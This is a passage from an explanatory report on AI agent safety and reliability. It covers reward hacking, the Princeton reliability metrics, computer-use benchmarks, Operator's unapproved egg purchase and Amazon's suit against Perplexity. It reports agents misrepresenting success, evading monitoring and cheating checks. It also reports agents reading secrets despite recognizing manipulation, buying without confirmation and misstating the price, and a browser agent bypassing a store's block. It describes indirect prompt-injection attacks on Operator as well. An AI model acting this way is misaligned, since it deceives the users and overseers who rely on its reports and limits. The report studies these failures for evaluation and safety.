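Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that the main reason is training. Developers have taught models to refuse largely by rating their text, and choosing a tool call may depend on partly separate processes that this training does not fully affect. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced personal details with blanks in its message to the user but included the real ones in the tool call. That fits the hypothesis, but behavior alone can't establish what happens inside a model.

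A training experiment at Anthropic offers more direct evidence. In it, a model that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Rogero writes that further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. If chat training rewards good answers and task training rewards passing a check, a model could learn to condemn cheating when it chats and still cheat to pass a check.

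Long jobs add to the problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite research in which models that resisted harmful requests in a single exchange might not resist them over several. An agent can also lose an early instruction when its harness compacts the history. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) links tasks into chains to imitate longer jobs. In Rogero's summary of the results, some models cheated on harder variants of the tasks but not on the standard ones, so difficulty may matter as well as length.

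A harmful request in a chat is usually made all at once, but an agent may encounter it as a series of steps that each look routine. For example, it may be permissible to look up a list of patients or a list of medicines, but combining the two reveals which patients take which medicines. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an attack study in which sequences of individually harmless tool calls produced harmful results more than 90% of the time. Their own rules check each call separately, so they would miss such a sequence.

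An agent may also assume that something else will stop a harmful step. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude recognized an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow proper security practices. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls, and the blocking software did stop this attempt. A keyword search classified 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as ones where the model acknowledged the risk and went ahead. The researchers consider this share approximate because words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" can trigger the search in any legal task.

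### Whether the tests exaggerate the gap

The scenarios are artificial. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools return all their data to any query, with no login and no consequences. The researchers regard the results without blocking as an upper limit on what the agents would attempt. A model might behave differently in a hospital's real system, where it would have to get past other controls first.

Evidence from real work supports part of this objection. Zhang studied 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from agents used at the research organization Transluce. About 2% involved severe misrepresentation of success, and about another 2% involved severe evasion of monitoring, such as falsely claiming that a review agent had approved a change. These figures leave out milder cases, but they are far below the worst scores on Gray Swan's tracker, so test scenarios are a poor guide to how often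 agents cheat in daily use. But the scenarios did not create the behavior. Agents have also made false reports in real incidents, including a tip to a police website.

User complaints are less useful for estimating a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 217 of them labeled as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and no one knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported.

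There is less evidence that model judges inflate the numbers. *Mind the GAP* used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls, and AgentHarm uses fixed conditions for most of its scoring. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge with human reviewers on programming tasks and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. AISI revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false accusations and treats its counts as lower limits. The judges in Advani's study of customer-service agents tended to believe false reports, which would lower the numbers rather than inflate them.

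Ambiguous cases remain difficult for both people and models to judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by building loopholes into coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This detection is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

Audits may be more likely to undercount cheating than to overcount it. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while Kouremetis measured 33.0% with an ordinary prompt. The two audits covered different models, which may account for much of the difference. NIST reviewers confirmed each successful case of cheating by hand, so false alarms are unlikely, but the agency warns that its search tool may have missed other cases.

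The trajectory has so far been dependable evidence of what an agent did. METR's collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception. No agent in the collection took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

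## Running the same task many times: the Princeton reliability study

A trajectory shows what an agent did in one run, but the next run of the same task may go differently. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran agents on each task repeatedly, reworded the requests, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. They treat reliability as a set of properties separate from average success. Their main finding is that 24 months of model releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability.

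### Ideas from aviation and nuclear power

Rabanser and colleagues name four properties that matter in aviation and nuclear power, where regulators do not approve an aircraft or a reactor on its average performance. Consistency means behaving the same way every time. In the United States, the aviation regulator requires this of flight-critical software, and the nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for reactor computers. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change, so aviation sensors must pass tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. Predictability means knowing in advance how a system is likely to fail. Nuclear analysts model thousands of possible failures and estimate their probabilities. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means limiting the damage when something fails. The aviation target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

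Engineers in these fields define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate this probability for an AI agent yet. Researchers don't agree on what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. The range of requests and conditions isn't fixed either, because users can ask for anything and websites and tools keep changing. The study's twelve metrics therefore describe an agent's behavior but don't give its probability of failure.

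### How the metrics work

Four metrics measure consistency. The first, outcome consistency, shows whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

With five runs per task, an agent scores 1 on a task it solves every time, 0.36 on a task it solves four times and 0.04 on a task it solves three times. Its outcome consistency across one task of each kind would be 0.47. The formula comes from the variance of pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing this by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

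An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1. This is deliberate, because an airline can plan around an agent that always fails at the same kind of refund, but not around one that approves a refund three times and denies the identical request twice.

The first version of the formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, even one the agent solved four times out of five, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. As a result, the early figures made agents look more erratic than they were. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the draft study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The tracker's averages, which use the corrected formula and include some newer models, run from 0.55 to 0.87.

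Two other consistency metrics compare the agent's steps across runs, one by how often it uses each type of action and the other by the order of the actions. The fourth measures how much the agent's cost, running time and use of other resources vary. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for, even if it succeeds both times.

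Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The changes are tool faults, differently formatted data and reworded requests. If rewording the requests lowers an agent's accuracy from 75% to 60%, the agent scores 0.8 on that metric.

To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how well these numbers match the results. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave a higher number to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its user can't tell which tasks to check.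 The Brier score, which combines both qualities, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, or 0.79 for that agent.

The last two metrics measure safety. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of a list of rules. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations that did occur, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The two combine as follows:

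safety = 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm score)

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that agent a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400. Subtracting each from 1 gives a violation rate of 0.064 and an average severity of 0.600. Their product is 0.038, so the safety score is 0.962. The score is high because violations were rare, even though their average severity was above the medium weight.

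The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging it in could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

### The experiment

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors in the answer key, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right, but answering them requires web searches, files or short programs. One question asks for the latest census population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more.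 Answers must match the key, apart from small differences in format.

Each agent ran every task five times. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and the researchers set it to zero on models where this was possible. The runs still differed because of tiny rounding differences in the computation, which depend on how busy the server is. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures some developers use.

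GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers changed the data format by renaming fields and making changes such as turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.

Before publishing the final version, the researchers found that agents could cheat on GAIA in their harness. The correct answers were in a folder the agents could read, and some file paths revealed which benchmark it was. In many cases, agents went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked the common websites hosting the answers. They also fixed faults that had worked against the agents, such as a missing software component that made them fail every task with an Excel file.

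### What improved and what did not

The tracker added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 after the draft study. In late November 2026, its newest model was from May, so it had no results for the models that lead Gray Swan's ranking. The table's figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and the tracker's benchmark pages.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
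|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Google released the two Gemini models 11 months apart. Accuracy on GAIA rose by 24 percentage points in that time, while overall reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Across all the models, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. They suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools makes steady behavior easier than the open web does.

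The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. Averaged over both benchmarks, even the least accurate agent, which solved 16.7% of its tasks, has a reliability score of 0.69, which leaves little room to improve. The highest score, 0.87, closes more than half of the gap between 0.69 and a perfect score.

Outcome consistency was low for many agents. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA, which means that it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 42% and 63% of the tasks, depending on how evenly the results split. But an agent can score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on Princeton's GAIA page solved 12.9% of the tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest of the 15 agents. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they have more ways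 to solve a problem.

Agents tended to use similar actions from run to run but in a different order. The order can matter, for example when an agent cancels one restaurant booking before finding another. On GAIA, consistency scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. Some of this gap is built into the metrics, because using different actions also changes the sequence.

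Most agents lost little or no accuracy when tools failed or data changed format. But the result for tool failures is weaker than it looks. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding. Only about one fault in ten remains after all three, so an agent would see an error in roughly 2% of its calls. The researchers note that their changes to the data format cover only a few of the disruptions in real use.

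Rewording had a larger effect. The agent with the highest reliability on GAIA solved 68.5% of the tasks as originally written, but its score of 0.77 for rewording implies that it solved only about 53% when the same requests came in casual language. Rabanser and colleagues note that misreading a question on the open web can lead an agent to run an entirely different search, while an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from. Some of the drop may also come from errors in GPT-4o's rewordings, because the filtering they describe removed only formatting leftovers and very short versions, so a version that had lost a detail could have stayed in.

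Newer models, particularly Claude models, estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but they are not steadily better at telling which tasks they got right. Discrimination, which measures this second ability, fell on τ-bench from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52, close to guessing. This limits how useful self-reported confidence can be. For most of the models tested on τ-bench, letting the agent finish the half of an airline's cases it was most confident about and sending the rest to staff would have been little better than picking cases at random.

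Benchmark errors also distort these measures. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so looks overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability score was 0.56 on the original 50 airline tasks and 0.78 on the 26 clean ones.

The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones. On τ-bench, the most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, but GPT-4o rated the severity, and the formula that converted its ratings to severity levels was lenient. GPT-4o's instructions describe a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example, but the formula counts that rating as medium.

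Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do and that model judges are not fully reliable either. They also used only one harness for each benchmark, and other harnesses could give different results. They plan to repeat the tests with Claude Code and Codex, which many programmers use.

### Longer tasks

Another way to test reliability is to make the tasks longer. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) did this with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs.

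In the basic harness, the average success rate was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours and 52.1% on the longest. The decline varied widely by type of work. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document job that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need as few as four tool calls, so the time a person needs can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

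Results on short tasks did not always predict results on long ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 34.3% of the longest, while Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 74.7% to 54.5%. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks but fourth on the longest. These figures are pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, so they measure how average success changes with task length but not how consistently an agent repeats a result.

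Khanal and colleagues conclude that one mistake makes the next more likely. This is plausible, but their figures don't support it as a general rule. They argue that success declines faster on longer tasks than it would if each step had the same independent chance of failing. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They assume that the tasks of 30 minutes to two hours are four times as long, so it should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of those, but it solved 22.2%. When the same calculation is applied to the other models, however, eight of the ten did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for instance, solved 84.8% when the formula predicts 74%.

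The study also tries to detect what the researchers call a meltdown, when an agent stops making sensible progress and starts looping or contradicting itself. They look at the last five tool calls and calculate the entropy of the mix of tools, a measure of how evenly the calls are spread:

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of the calls that went to tool i. Five calls to the same tool give an entropy of 0, and five calls to five different tools give 2.32. The researchers count a meltdown when the entropy exceeds 1.711 and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

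The strongest models had the most meltdowns by this measure. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although they also earned the most partial credit. Most of the weaker models had no meltdowns. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the strong models' more ambitious strategies, which sometimes break down.

A simpler explanation is that the measure detects varied tool use. With five calls, the entropy can exceed 1.711 only if the agent has used at least four different tools. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, runs a command and writes up the result would exceed the threshold. The measure also misses the most obvious kind of looping, because an agent stuck repeating one search would have an entropy of 0. The researchers set the threshold using runs on short tasks, and it may not separate confusion from normal work on long ones.

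The second harness let agents save notes, which it then added to every later prompt. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, this didn't improve any model's average partial-credit score, and it lowered the scores of six, including Kimi K2.5's, which fell by 0.14. The set-up put note-taking at some disadvantage, because saving notes takes steps, the notes lengthen later prompts, and the harness stopped any run that had used 120,000 input tokens. This was also a simple design, and the more selective methods that Anthropic offers developers might still help.

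In an early trial, three models on free accounts reached their daily limits after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement, even if agents become more reliable as they become more capable, because agents are far from perfect accuracy and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. They accept that an agent that is always right is also always consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. Until agents reach that point, it matters whether their failures cluster in certain tasks, because a developer can find the cause or keep those tasks away from the agent only if they do.

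The formula for outcome consistency shows where each side is right. An agent with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96, however its failures are spread, so measuring its consistency would add little. The most accurate agents on the tracker solve about 80% of their tasks, and an agent at that level could score anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so its consistency is still worth measuring.

Accuracy and reliability have risen together more closely than expected from the researchers' argument. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.9, and the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. On GAIA alone, the correlation is about 0.76. Some of the correlation comes from the scoring, because an overconfident agent gets a better Brier score whenever it succeeds more often. A company that chose an agent by accuracy alone would still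 usually get one with a high overall reliability score.

The individual metrics are more informative than the overall reliability score. Two agents on the GAIA page solved similar shares of the tasks, 34.4% and 33.2%, but when tools failed, the first lost no accuracy and the second lost 38% of its accuracy. The overall score can mislead when read alone. One agent solved 25.7% of the GAIA tasks but has a reliability of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved three times as many.

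A second version of the objection is that users might tolerate unpredictable failures if they were rare enough. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that high-stakes work without supervision would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. If an airline's agent handled 10,000 bookings a day, it would make 100 mistakes a day at 99% accuracy and one every ten days at 99.999%. Even METR's stricter time horizon, the length of task an agent is predicted to complete with 80% probability, uses a far lower standard.

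The researchers doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach such levels. They expect that going from 99% to 99.9% reliability will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. But they acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach 100% in about three years. They haven't tested either projection, and their scores can't show which is right, because a reliability of 0.9 on this scale doesn't mean that the agent works 90% of the time.

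How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can usefully assist a programmer who reviews each change, but is unacceptable when nobody reviews its actions. For some jobs, consistency is a fault. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

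## Agents that operate websites and desktop software

The airline agent in τ-bench books a flight by filling in the named fields of a tool. An agent that works through a website or a desktop program has to find and press the right button on a screen designed for people. Working through a screen creates new kinds of mistakes and makes the results harder to check.

### How an agent sees and clicks

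A model that works from a page's code names the button, link or text box it wants to use. One that works from a screenshot gives coordinates, such as a click 640 pixels from the left edge and 212 from the top. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that each view is incomplete. The code shows what an element means when it looks ambiguous, while the screenshot shows the layout, such as which of two identical "Select" buttons is beside the cheaper flight.

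A page may change between the time an agent takes a screenshot and the time it acts, for example when a pop-up appears where a button was. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long desktop jobs by the research group XLANG Lab, includes a booking task with a moving pop-up for this reason. A redesign causes similar trouble for an agent that relies on a button's old position.

If a slow page looks the same after a click, an agent may decide that the click missed and try again, which could place two orders on a payment page. In one run that Dong and colleagues examined, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Among 122 real failures, this kind of repetition was the most common cause, at 29.5%, while choosing the wrong control or coordinates accounted for only 7%. Finding the right button therefore no longer seems to be the main difficulty, although these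 shares are approximate because the model judges that helped label the failures often disagreed about causes.

Logins stop many agents altogether. OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the company trained it to hand control to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out software. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler called the constant pausing one of Operator's biggest limitations.

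Operator also misread pages. Fowler asked it to find a cheaper internet plan than his $68-a-month plan, and it reported one for $13. The page listed "-$13", meaning $13 less than he was paying. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and reported that the price would go up by $16 after an introductory period.

### Page text mistaken for instructions

Anyone who can write on a web page, for example in a product review or a comment, can also try to misdirect an agent by including instructions for it. The agent may follow them because the harness puts the user's request and the page's content into the same prompt, and the model has no completely reliable way to tell which text to obey. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

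Willison (2025) describes how Johann Rehberger found attacks of this kind that worked on Operator. One used the title of an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Operator usually asked the user before submitting a form, but Rehberger noticed that this step did not cover pages that send text to their server as the visitor types. An attacker could use such a page to collect private information before Operator asked for confirmation.

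The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed against a current agent. A script that checks only the user's task would miss this kind of leak, because the leak is a side effect.

### Scripts that inspect the final state

Early tests avoided live pages. *Mind2Web* (2023) used saved copies of real websites and gave its agent only the text. Its scoring compared the agent's steps with a recording of a person doing the same task, so it penalized harmless differences in method. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that the scoring required an agent to type into a text box immediately, but its own agent clicked on the box first, as many people do.

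WebArena, also from 2023, instead scores the result. It runs working copies of sites such as an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and a script checks the agent's answer, the final web address or the content of a page. In 2024, OSWorld extended this method to whole computers, with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Its scripts check the files and settings the agent leaves behind. Using copies also protects outsiders, because a form submitted by mistake on a live site can reach real people, as a false police tip did in 2026.

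Scores on OSWorld rose quickly. *Computer Use Gains Momentum* reports 22% for the Claude model that Anthropic released for computer use in October 2024 and 38.1% for the model behind Operator a few months later. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. Agents can now do most of these tasks, but the median task takes a person only about two minutes.

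The scripts' verdicts are also sometimes wrong. Dong and colleagues reviewed the screenshots and action logs of 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was impossible or the environment was broken.

| Benchmark | What the script checks | Failures reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
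|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files, settings and program state | 57 | 10 |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page content | 23 | 5 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 |
| AssistantBench | Answer compared with a reference | 23 | 5 |
| WorkArena | Records in office software | 24 | 0 |

One WebArena task asked the agent to list which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the scoring script, which compares an answer with stored text, marked the run as a failure. One OSWorld task asked for the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery.

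WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, which suggests that checking database records is more reliable than matching text, although 24 runs are too few to be sure. The overall rate of wrong verdicts is also uncertain. It ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer, on the 104 runs that every reviewer labeled, which included all the hardest cases. Without screenshots, the two model judges found only 8 and 6 successes that the scripts had missed, instead of 14 and 10.

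Faulty benchmark tasks matter more as scores rise, because stronger agents fail fewer of the valid tasks and the faulty ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Agents probably can't earn some of the last 16.5% on OSWorld-Verified without cheating.

Dong and colleagues reviewed only runs marked as failures, so their audit could not find runs that passed by mistake. *OSWorld 2.0* gives an example. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the script checks only the places along the way, an agent can submit a driving route and pass.

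### Live websites

A copy of a website made for testing agents never changes its layout or blocks visitors that appear to be software. To test agents under more realistic conditions, *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. People judged the runs, and most of the agents completed only about 30% of the tasks. Developers had been reporting much better results on an earlier test, WebVoyager, where OpenAI's agent scored 87%.

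Xue and colleagues concluded that the earlier scores had exaggerated what agents could do. Comparing 87% with 30% is a little unfair, because the 30% describes most agents and not OpenAI's in particular. Live pages can't explain the whole difference, because WebVoyager also uses them. The weaknesses the researchers list suggest that the tasks themselves explain part of it. Agents overlooked limits on numbers and dates, explored too little and relied too much on keyword searches. An agent with those habits might type "hotel under $150" into a search box and never find the price filter.

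*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 22 combinations of model and harness on the same tasks. The best, GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct, completed 42.3% of them for $171. The harness had a large effect on cost. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 36.7% of the tasks for $246 in SeeAct and 40.0% for $1,577 in another harness, Browser-Use. These models are now more than a year old, so their scores don't show what current agents can do.

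Testing on live sites makes scores harder to compare because the web changes between tests run months apart. It also makes failures harder to interpret. In an AssistantBench run, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. Dong and colleagues classed this as a broken task, which is a fair way to judge the agent, but a user would still not have found a restaurant.

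### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because the original test had become too easy. The new version has 108 tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original. To avoid the problems of live sites, the designers built 31 web services, including e-mail, banking and team chat, and filled them with consistent records for an imaginary user.

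In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, fills in an old-fashioned web form and works out the right amount from messy receipts, matching them against e-mails and bank charges. It also needs personal details that aren't in the request but are in an earlier claim. While it works, a new e-mail arrives that changes the job. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, played by a second model that knows a limited set of facts.

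A script compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, on average about 27 per task. A task counts as complete only if the agent gets the full score, but the agent also receives a partial score. Models judge points that a script can't, such as whether an e-mail is appropriate, and these make up 11.5% of the total. Two people worked through each task from start to finish before the designers accepted it, and several agents tried it to expose loopholes.

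The table shows the best setting for each model with a limit of 500 steps. Costs are averages per attempt.

| Model | Completed | Partial score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |
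| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

Dividing cost by completion rate gives about $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8, $200 for GPT-5.5 and $50 for MiniMax M3, although the weaker models probably completed mainly the easier tasks. The results predate the models that lead Gray Swan's ranking.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are only about five points apart on partial score, but Opus completed over 50% more tasks. Which figure matters depends on the job. A half-edited video may save a person an hour, but an expense claim with one wrong account code may be rejected.

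Agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Length is only part of the explanation, because agents did far worse even on the short tasks than on those in the original OSWorld. XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

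Agents do part of this work without clicking. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct requests to programs, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between such methods and the screen. A high score therefore partly reflects programming skill. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) goes further by giving its agent a separate command line inside the test computer. Its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because it also uses Qwen 3.7-Plus to play the user and judge the open-ended points, whereas XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

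For some tasks, the designers added separate checks for side effects. One agent published a project to a code-hosting site along with a file containing a secret access key. Another detected that the computer had only 398 megabytes free, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

### The $31 eggs

Operator also caused a side effect soon after its release. The AI Incident Database's *Instacart* page dates the incident to February 7, 2025. Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ..." and gave it his address. He also logged it in to his grocery delivery services, where he had saved his credit cards.

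Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on the site Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and he left his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and paid $18.24 in delivery, fees and a tip, for a total of $31.43. It told him about the order afterward but gave the price as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

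OpenAI's launch announcement said that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order, Futurism reported at the time. When Fowler contacted OpenAI, the company said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun introducing stricter requirements, including better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

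The word "occasionally" implies that there were other cases, but OpenAI didn't say how often they happen. Its reply also suggests that the model itself had to recognize when to ask for confirmation. If no cards had been saved, Operator would probably have had to stop for Fowler to enter payment details. A harness could block every order until the user approves it, whatever the model decides. But the harness would have to recognize every action that places an order, and Rehberger's forms show that such a rule can easily miss one.

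Outcome grading would have easily caught the error, because Fowler had asked only for information and there should have been no order. Operator's closing message mentioned the purchase but did not give its real price. According to AARP, OpenAI later promised that ChatGPT's agent mode would also ask permission before making a purchase, but acknowledged that risks remained.

### Whether a website must admit a customer's agent

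The shop Fowler wanted an agent to use had not objected to it, but Amazon objects to the shopping assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. According to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released, within 24 hours, a version of Comet that evaded it.

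Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argues that a store may decide which software can use its site, even when a customer has allowed that software to use their account. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* lists Amazon's other complaints: Comet broke the terms of service, made shopping worse and put privacy at risk, and Amazon has to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers.

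Perplexity replies that its assistant did Amazon no real harm. According to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the company argued in its appeal that the ban was meant to stifle rivals in AI.

A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store while the case continued. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, canceled that order. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the law covers a person who enters a computer system, and that because the assistant is a tool, the person entering Amazon's system was the customer. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party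 Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, adds that the court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

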